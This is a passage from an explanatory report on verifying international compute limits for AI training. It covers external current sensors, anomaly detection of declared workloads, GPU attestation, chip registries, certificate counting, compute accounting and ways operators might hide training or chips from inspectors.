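All these results depend on the readings being genuine. As Gargiulo and Kulp point out, software under the operator's control collects them, so the operator could invent them or replay readings from an innocent job. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores a partial way around this problem, using timing and memory measurements that reflect a GPU's activity even when its firmware is untrusted. These measurements give signs of how heavily the operator is using a chip, but a state needs to know more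 than that.

### Measuring the current from outside

A sensor outside the chip avoids the problem of forged readings. Rahman and Tajdari got a hint of its value when they plugged a desktop computer into a power meter to check the GPU's own figures. For ordinary work, the meter and the GPU agreed closely on changes in power. But some of the disguises kept the computer's main processor unusually busy, and the meter picked up this extra power, which the GPU's readings left out.

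Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a coil around an H200's supply cables and measured the electric current about 10 million times per second. They made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, and trained a random forest to sort them into training, inference and non-AI work. It was correct 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data, compared with 55% for always guessing "training".

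The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training. It mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the current drops briefly and its frequencies change. Inspectors might be able to use a slower sensor, because accuracy was still about 95% with 1/256 as many samples.

The researchers also made 680 recordings of disguised training. When they tested the classifier on a disguise it had not seen, it caught at least 99% of the training for three of the four types. For the fourth, which diluted small updates with a lot of inference, it caught between 48% and 88%. Adding a rule to detect the brief drop in current raised this to at least 98%.

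The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69% in the models for which the researchers reported the effect on speed. If training on a large cluster slowed by as much, the 84-day run in the earlier example would take between 117 and 274 days, giving inspectors more time to find it.

These figures come from one GPU and a narrow kind of inference. A language model first processes the user's prompt, many tokens at once, and then generates its answer one token at a time. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings covered only work like prompt processing. This makes the comparison with training demanding, because prompt processing loads the chip much as training does, but it leaves out generation, which dominates reinforcement learning.

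Someone also has to install external sensors on the operator's machines, protect the sensors from interference and perhaps stay on site. The operator has reason to object, because researchers have used similar measurements to work out a neural network's structure and even recover its weights. A state would probably have to analyze the recordings inside the facility, on a computer that released only the result.

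### Learning only the declared work

Both classifiers learned from labeled examples of training, so their results depend on how well the examples match what an operator actually does. Scher and Thiergart discuss an alternative in which the verifier records the permitted jobs running on the operator's own chips and later looks for anything that differs. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) appears to be the first test of this idea with an external sensor.

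Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of supply current from one H200 running a small language model. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the current into five-second windows and describe each with 25 numbers, such as the share of the signal in a given frequency band.
2. Take recordings of declared work and split them repeatedly at random according to these numbers. An unusual window ends up alone after only a few splits, which gives a score for how unusual it is.
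3. Score a separate set of declared recordings, and set the threshold so that 5% of them exceed it.
4. Monitor the chip continuously, and raise an alarm when three of five successive windows exceed the threshold.

None of these steps requires an example of training. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid training episodes of 5 seconds to 4 minutes within text generation. The monitor detected all 188 complete episodes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, though an alarm was already active when 47 of them started. In separate recordings of training disguised in other ways, the method flagged at least 99.9% of training windows.

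The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but 29 minutes of that time. It raised none while the chip was generating text, but Kimpson calculates that a test this short is consistent with a true rate as high as 6.3 false alarms per hour.

An alarm from this monitor means only that the work was undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. It also flagged a job that performed the steps of training but discarded every update. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation without proving a violation.

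With this approach, the parties to a treaty would need only a list of permitted jobs, not a perfect definition of training, and inspectors would look into anything else. But the list might have to be long. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the monitor flagged all of it, even though prompt reading is inference, just as text generation is. A company that serves dozens of models to millions of users would have far more to declare. Reinforcement learning would also remain a problem, because if the list includes text generation, generating answers for a training run would presumably raise no alarm.

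### When the reference recording is wrong

The method depends entirely on the reference, the recordings of declared work. The program learns what declared work looks like from some of these recordings (the learning set), and the others determine the threshold (the threshold set). Kimpson deliberately introduced errors into each set.

| Error in the reference | Result | Would the verifier notice? |
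|---|---|---|
| Both sets contain only text generation | in alarm for 99.97% of declared idle time | yes |
| The learning set contains only text generation, but the threshold set also contains idle time | missed all 188 episodes, with no false alarms | no |
| About 5% of the threshold set is training | missed the hidden training that most resembled declared work | no |
| About 7% of the learning set is training | missed ordinary full fine-tuning | no |

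In the second row, the program has learned only text generation, so it gives idle time high scores. The threshold rises until most idle windows fall below it. Hidden training scores lower than idle time here, so it falls below the threshold too. The monitor then raises no alarm whatever happens, so the verifier gets the result it hopes for even when there is hidden training.

This error could happen without cheating if an inspector forgot to record one of the declared jobs. An operator that wanted to cheat would need little time. In Kimpson's test, adding 18 windows of training (90 seconds of recording) to the threshold set was enough to hide one of the disguised runs completely.

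A verifier can check for such failures by running a job it knows to be training and seeing whether the monitor flags it. This test exposed the error in the second row, where the monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, but not the 90 seconds of contamination, because ordinary training still scored above the raised threshold. The test job has to resemble declared work as closely as the hidden job would, so the verifier still has to anticipate how an operator might hide training.

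References also go out of date. In a rough check, Kimpson used about four minutes of text generation from one day as the reference. The check flagged 29% of text generation from other days and 11% of the rest of the same recording. Kimpson recommends recording the reference over several sessions, with the verifier present to make sure the operator runs only what it has declared.

The experiment's main limitation is its scale. The model had 168 million parameters, less than 1/2,000 of the 4 × 10^11 in the earlier example model, and it ran on a single GPU. The disguises were fixed in advance, so no operator adjusted them in response to the monitor, and they did not include the diluted small updates that had caused the most trouble for the other two studies.

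Kimpson's results also raise doubts about moving a classifier from one setup to another. Kimpson trained two classifiers on Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings and applied them to the new ones. The classifier trained on disguises flagged all prompt reading as training, and the one trained without them completely missed one hidden run. Differences in equipment may explain part of this, since Kimpson's processing reached only 91% accuracy on the original recordings. But both studies used the same kind of GPU and sensor, and an inspectorate would face much larger differences between sites.

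### From one GPU to a whole site

Metering a building's power supply would be less work than clamping a coil to each of 10,000 GPUs, but Koopmanschap and Barten are pessimistic about this approach. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, as do many other industrial facilities, so the size of the load does not show that the site is an AI data center.

The rhythm of a data centre's power draw may help reveal training. When thousands of GPUs train together, they all compute at the same time and then exchange results, roughly once per second, so their power draw rises and falls with each step. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a program that tracks this rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with a 1% false-alarm rate, using only two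 power readings per second.

They also simulated eight ways of disguising the rhythm. The most effective hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute windows, but the program still caught 87% of such runs within a day. In a small real training run, this disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result. The power data came from a model of a data center, and the researchers had no measurements to check their model of inference against. The program also detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so processing a large batch of documents could produce a similar rhythm and a false alarm.

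### What a network tap adds

Power and temperature are side effects of a cluster's work, but a network tap, which copies the data passing between machines, records part of the work directly. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the traffic characteristic of training stays on a cluster's internal network, so a verifier has to place the tap inside the data center.

Baker and colleagues consider two places to tap data traffic. Tapping the connections between individual GPUs would reveal the most, but these links carry terabytes per second and use NVIDIA's proprietary designs. Tapping the network between servers, which carries around 100 gigabytes per second, is more practical. Even at that rate, one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to keep a random sample or process the data immediately.

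Traffic volume alone can help distinguish training from inference. If copies of the example model train together on different servers, they have to share their adjustments to the weights at every step, and these can take up as much space as the weights themselves, or 800 gigabytes. Servers that each run their own copy to answer questions need to exchange little more than text. A tap might also help detect reinforcement learning, because the chips that generate answers need fresh weights as the model improves, so repeated deliveries of 800 gigabytes to a supposed inference site would call for an explanation.

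The content would reveal even more. The taps in Baker and colleagues' proposal also sample the small programs sent to the GPUs. The verifier reruns some of these programs on a trusted computer to confirm they do what they appear to do, then checks whether everything it has collected fits the declared job. Nobody yet knows how to do that final check reliably.

Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the network instead of analyzing it. In their example, groups of 128 chips have fast connections within the group and very slow ones to the outside. At one megabyte per second, a group could send out about 250,000 tokens of text per second, but sharing 800 gigabytes of adjustments to a model would take more than nine days. The slow connections would make it very hard for the groups to train one large model together, and would slow the delivery of updated weights for reinforcement learning.

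The limit does not restrict training within a group. At 50% utilization, 128 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about six months, but 10^25 would take five years. Researchers are also finding ways to train with less communication, so the states would have to revise the permitted speed.

### What attestation would contribute

Attestation could make readings from inside the chip much harder to forge. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that their results depend on: a way to read the sensors that the operator cannot tamper with, a signed channel to the verifier, and secure boot for the monitoring software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, state that tamper-resistant readings and attested monitoring firmware do not exist yet. If a manufacturer built them, an exchange might work like this:

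1. The verifier sends a nonce, and the GPU returns an attestation report that includes a measurement of its monitoring firmware.
2. The firmware reads the sensors every second and numbers each reading, so that gaps are visible.
3. Every few minutes, it signs a batch of readings with a key held in the GPU, and includes a hash of the previous batch.
4. The verifier checks the signatures, the numbering and the hashes, and then runs the classifier on its own computer.

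The amount of data would be small, since nine four-byte readings per second come to about 3 megabytes per GPU per day, or 31 gigabytes for 10,000 GPUs. Keeping the classifier away from the operator would also make it harder to design disguises around it, which mattered a great deal in Rahman and Tajdari's final round. It is unclear whether all nine readings remain available in confidential mode.

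With this arrangement, a state could be confident that a particular GPU had produced the readings and that approved firmware had recorded them. It would still have to infer the kind of work from the readings. In the hardest case, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier missed more than half of the training even with untampered data, so a signature would not have helped. Workload certificates would avoid this guesswork because they rely on an examination of the job's code and data, but the problem of disguised code would have to be solved first.

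A current sensor does not need the GPU's signature, but attestation could still support it. The attestation report identifies the GPU's type and firmware, which the verifier needs to know to choose a reference. If the GPU also signed its power readings, the verifier could compare them with the sensor's. A lasting disagreement would suggest that someone had tampered with one or the other, or had moved the sensor to a different machine.

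Attestation might be most useful while the verifier is recording the reference. Kimpson's method fails without warning if the operator trains a model during the recording, and an inspector beside the machine cannot tell whether this is happening. But if the operator runs only an approved program in a confidential virtual machine, with the GPU bound to it, the evidence that can identify the model that ran could also show that no training program was present. The parties would then have to keep confidential mode on during normal service, because encryption changes the timing of the work and probably its electrical signature.

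## Chips and work that nobody reports

Even perfect evidence about declared work can't rule out undeclared work. A signed record covers one job and the chips that ran it. If a GPU never receives a request, or the operator deletes a certificate instead of handing it over, the evidence the state receives looks the same as it would if nothing were missing.

Suppose a data center has 10,000 MI455X GPUs, and for 90 days a state receives flawless evidence that 9,500 of them only served a chatbot. The other 500, which would fill about seven Helios racks, never report. At their peak 16-bit speed, they could perform

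500 × (5.03 × 10^15) × (7.776 × 10^6) = 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is twice a limit of 10^25. At 40% utilization, they would stay under the limit with 16-bit numbers (7.8 × 10^24) but would exceed it six times over with 4-bit numbers (6.3 × 10^25).

The operator could create a gap of this size in several ways, which call for different remedies.

| What the operator does | What the state receives | What could expose it |
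|---|---|---|
| Leaves 500 GPUs out of its declaration | valid reports from all 9,500 declared GPUs | a registry of every GPU sold |
| Declares 500 working GPUs broken | an excuse instead of 500 reports | inspection of the broken GPUs |
| Withholds the certificates for 5% of the work | valid reports from all 10,000 GPUs, and certificates for the other 95% | a secure count of certificates, or compute accounting |
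| Adds the hidden hours to declared jobs | complete accounts, with jobs that seem slow | estimates of how long the jobs should take |

### Matching reports to a registry

A registry lists the identity of every chip an operator should have. The state compares this list with the identities in the reports. If a registered GPU sends no report, the operator has to explain whether it is missing, broken or just not reporting. If an unlisted GPU sends a report, the registry is incomplete.

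NVIDIA already includes a unique identifier for each GPU in its attestation results. A registry should use identities backed by the GPU's own key, because the serial numbers that ordinary software collects can be wrong. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes mention a bug in the company's inventory software that listed duplicate serial numbers for GB200 GPUs. In a treaty registry, the same mistake could make two chips look like one.

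Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking new chips from the factory to work because so few companies are involved. Only three, for example, make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. For chips already sold, they cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Far fewer chips have a known location, as the facilities Epoch AI identified held only 15% of them.

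Broken chips are another weak point, because even an honest operator will always have some GPUs that have failed and can't respond to attestation requests. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that governments buy broken AI chips and certify their destruction, so that nobody can repair them for use in an unmonitored facility.

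Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and owner of a random sample of chips, from manufacture to destruction. If 500 of 10,000 registered GPUs were not where the operator claimed, inspectors who checked 60 of the 10,000 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But a sample drawn from the registry cannot include chips that were never registered.

### Repeated challenges and location

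A state can send fresh nonces at unpredictable times to check that the same GPU remains available for months, but this does not show what the GPU does between responses.

The operator could also move the GPU to a hidden site, forward each nonce there and send back the signed reply. The move would not appear in NVIDIA's results, which have no field for location. If the operator had extracted the GPU's key, a program could sign the replies with it while the GPU worked elsewhere without reporting.

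*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes Brass and Aarne's 2024 proposal for countering relayed answers. Servers at known locations challenge the chip and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the round trip through optical fiber takes one millisecond, the chip is at most about 100 kilometers away. An operator can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't speed it up.

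Today's attestation is too slow for this. It took about a second in Chantasantitam and colleagues' prototype, long enough for a signal to travel around the world several times. A chip would need a separate function that signs a short reply almost instantly.

If a large share of registered chips had such a function, the authorities would notice when many of them stopped reporting at once. An operator could avoid this by using unregistered chips, but would need to smuggle or manufacture them on a large scale.

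### Topology certificates

Older and consumer GPUs often have no signing key that a verifier can use. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) identifies a GPU by its timing instead. A program measures how many clock cycles each of the GPU's main computing units takes to reach different regions of memory. The resulting certificate contains hashes of the program, its settings and a summary of the results, along with evidence about the GPU's location. A verifier can check the certificate without owning a GPU.

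The timing pattern hardly changed on an RTX 5090, a consumer card, during six hours at full load. The pattern also reveals the type of hardware. The B200 combines two pieces of silicon, and the program found two groups of 74 computing units, with a 30-cycle delay in reaching memory on the other side. To check the B200's location, Alpay and Alpay timed signals from 169 internet measurement points and discarded one impossible reading. The remaining readings placed the GPU within 44 kilometers of its claimed data center and ruled out all 11 false locations tested.

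The method was designed for a customer who rents a GPU and runs the program on it, and it would be weaker against an operator under a treaty. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that whoever controls the machine can refuse to run the program or cut the power. An operator who had measured the timing pattern could also presumably write software that returns the expected numbers, because the pattern is not secret in the way a private key is.

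It is also unclear whether the method could tell 10,000 GPUs of the same model apart. The test that identified individual chips with 100% accuracy compared two different products. For chips of the same model, Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research. The method might be most useful during inspections, when the verifier's own staff could run the program on old GPUs to add them to a registry.

### Certificates that never arrive

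Even if every GPU had trusted software that issued a workload certificate for each job, the operator could pass on the harmless certificates and delete the rest. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to prevent this.

The simplest method is a secure count. Each chip stores the number of certificates it has issued in memory that survives a restart, and that number can only increase. The state sends a nonce, and the chip signs the nonce and the count. If the count is 412 and the operator has handed over 409 certificates, three are missing. The count should include certificates that the chip is still producing, or an operator could hide a long job by never letting it finish.

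Including a hash of the previous certificate in each new one, as with the signed batches of sensor readings, would show where the gap is. If the operator removed number 200, the hash in number 201 would not match number 199. But if the operator removed the last ten certificates, the remaining chain would have no break, so the state would also need the chip to sign the latest number or hash together with a fresh nonce.

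A chip could instead keep its certificates in ordinary memory, provided it never lost power. The state could check that the chip had stayed on by giving it a password at start-up and asking for it back later. Keeping a chip on for months would be hard, because even honest operators have to restart machines.

All these methods depend on the trusted software running the whole time. If the operator ran a job under different firmware, the chip would issue no certificate and the count would stay the same.

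### Making the hours add up

Compute accounting looks for missing work without relying on the certificates to be complete. The state starts with the capacity it knows to exist and subtracts what the operator can explain:

unexplained hours = (GPUs × hours in the period) − hours in certificates − proven idle hours.

Over 90 days, 10,000 GPUs can provide 21.6 million GPU-hours. If the certificates cover 20.52 million and the operator can't prove that any GPU was idle, 1.08 million GPU-hours are unexplained, which equals 500 GPUs working for the full 90 days.

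The accounts would have to be very precise. At peak 16-bit speed, an MI455X cluster needs about 552,000 GPU-hours to perform 10^25 operations, or 2.6% of the total. At peak 4-bit speed, it needs 69,000, or 0.3%. Ordinary repairs and gaps between jobs could easily take up more time than that, so the operator would need to prove that chips reported as idle were not in use. External sensors, like the one Kimpson tested, could provide some of this evidence.

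An operator could also hide undeclared work by exaggerating how long its declared jobs took. Baker and colleagues list three signs of this: the jobs seem unnecessarily slow, the chips use more power than the jobs require, or the chips' detailed physical signals differ from what the verifier expects. To recognize these signs, the verifier has to know how fast a well-run job should be, which they list as an open research problem. Even if trusted software recorded the hours, the operator might overclock the chips, running them above their normal speed to fit more work into each hour.

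*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a simpler version for enforcing limits on how much computation cloud companies may supply to certain customers. The cloud company estimates the operations in each customer's jobs from the number of chips, their peak speed, their utilization and how long they were active. It then adds up the jobs and checks them against the chip-hours it billed. Billing records help because customers have a reason to dispute false charges. A developer that trains models in its own data center may have no such bills.

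### Silent chips in a cluster that reports

The 500 GPUs that don't report might be in the same cluster as the 9,500 that do, and exchange data with them without logging it. Baker and colleagues suggest having chips check their neighbors. Each chip could require its neighbors to present a certificate signed by the verifier. Encrypting the connection or repeating the check would stop the operator from swapping in another chip afterward.

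This would prevent silent GPUs from joining a job with the others, but not from working with each other. Baker and colleagues treat such a group as an undeclared cluster inside a known data center. They suggest borrowing a practice from nuclear inspectors, who check a building's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms.

A verifier could use attestation results from NVIDIA's switches to detect an unreported GPU within a server. According to NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims*, a switch's result can list its physical connections to GPUs, which the verifier can compare with the corresponding list in each GPU's result. If a switch lists connections to eight GPUs and the verifier has results from only seven, the missing result needs an explanation. Both lists are optional, so the agreement would have to require them.

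NVIDIA already has a tool that performs a related check in Protected PCIe mode. It counts the GPUs and switches, attests each one, and then checks that they are connected as expected, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture* page. The tool is for a single customer's system with eight GPUs and four switches, according to NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide*. Running it on every reported server in a large data center would not reveal one that the operator had left out.

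### Fleet monitoring and out-of-band attestation

Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for companies with many GPUs, is the closest thing NVIDIA offers to a live registry. It became generally available in May 2026 (Converge Digest, 2026). An agent program on each server sends NVIDIA an inventory and data on the GPUs' condition. NVIDIA checks attestation evidence daily or on demand, but only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, not for Hopper.

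Some features of NVIDIA's service would suit a treaty. The dashboard shows when each machine was last seen, so an enrolled machine that stops reporting is easy to spot. Customers can also request an inventory report with NVIDIA's digital signature, but the signature doesn't mean that the customer enrolled every machine. NVIDIA describes the service as opt-in, and an operator can remove the agent with one command.

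If the management software can't see one GPU in a server, the agent still reports the others. That is sensible for maintenance, but a treaty verifier would have to compare the number of GPUs reported with the number registered to notice the missing one.

According to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* guide, the service's attestation is for systems with confidential mode off, so a Blackwell GPU can pass attestation without that mode.

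The agent runs under the host's operating system, which the operator controls. Out-of-band attestation uses a separate path. According to NVIDIA's documentation, each switch tray in a GB200 rack has a management controller with its own network port. A verifier logs in to the controller, gets a list of components and sends a nonce. The controller collects signed measurements from each component. NVIDIA's example lists five components, including two NVSwitches.

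This would help if the operator had altered the main operating system, but the operator could still disconnect the port or refuse the login. The verifier also depends on the controller for the list of components. Evidence from separate parts is hard to combine securely. The summary of a June 2026 talk by two NVIDIA engineers lists binding components together to prevent relay and substitution as an open problem (Nertney and Gilson, 2026).

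### Hidden data centers

Neither these checks nor traffic monitoring can find a data center that the state doesn't know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* excludes undeclared computing resources from its scope. A registry might show that chips are missing, but the state would have to find them by other means.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, but might miss smaller ones. Seven Helios racks would almost certainly draw far less than 10 megawatts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests inspecting other places that use a lot of power, such as aluminum smelters, in case someone has secretly converted them into data centers.

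Baker and colleagues consider satellite images and inspections of suspected sites useful only as supplements, because a careful operator could evade them. They have more confidence in whistleblower programs, interviews, national intelligence and tracking chips from the factory. The methods can also reinforce one another. For example, an operator might avoid satellites by building a data center underwater, but few companies have experience with that, and their employees could report the project.

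Usage licenses like those Petrie proposed could make hiding chips less useful, because a hidden chip would have to request a license or stop running. Baker and colleagues suggest letting a known set of the operator's own chips grant the licenses, so that a rival state can monitor every request but not refuse it. This works only for chips with tamper-resistant licensing, so the millions of GPUs already sold without it could keep running at a hidden site.
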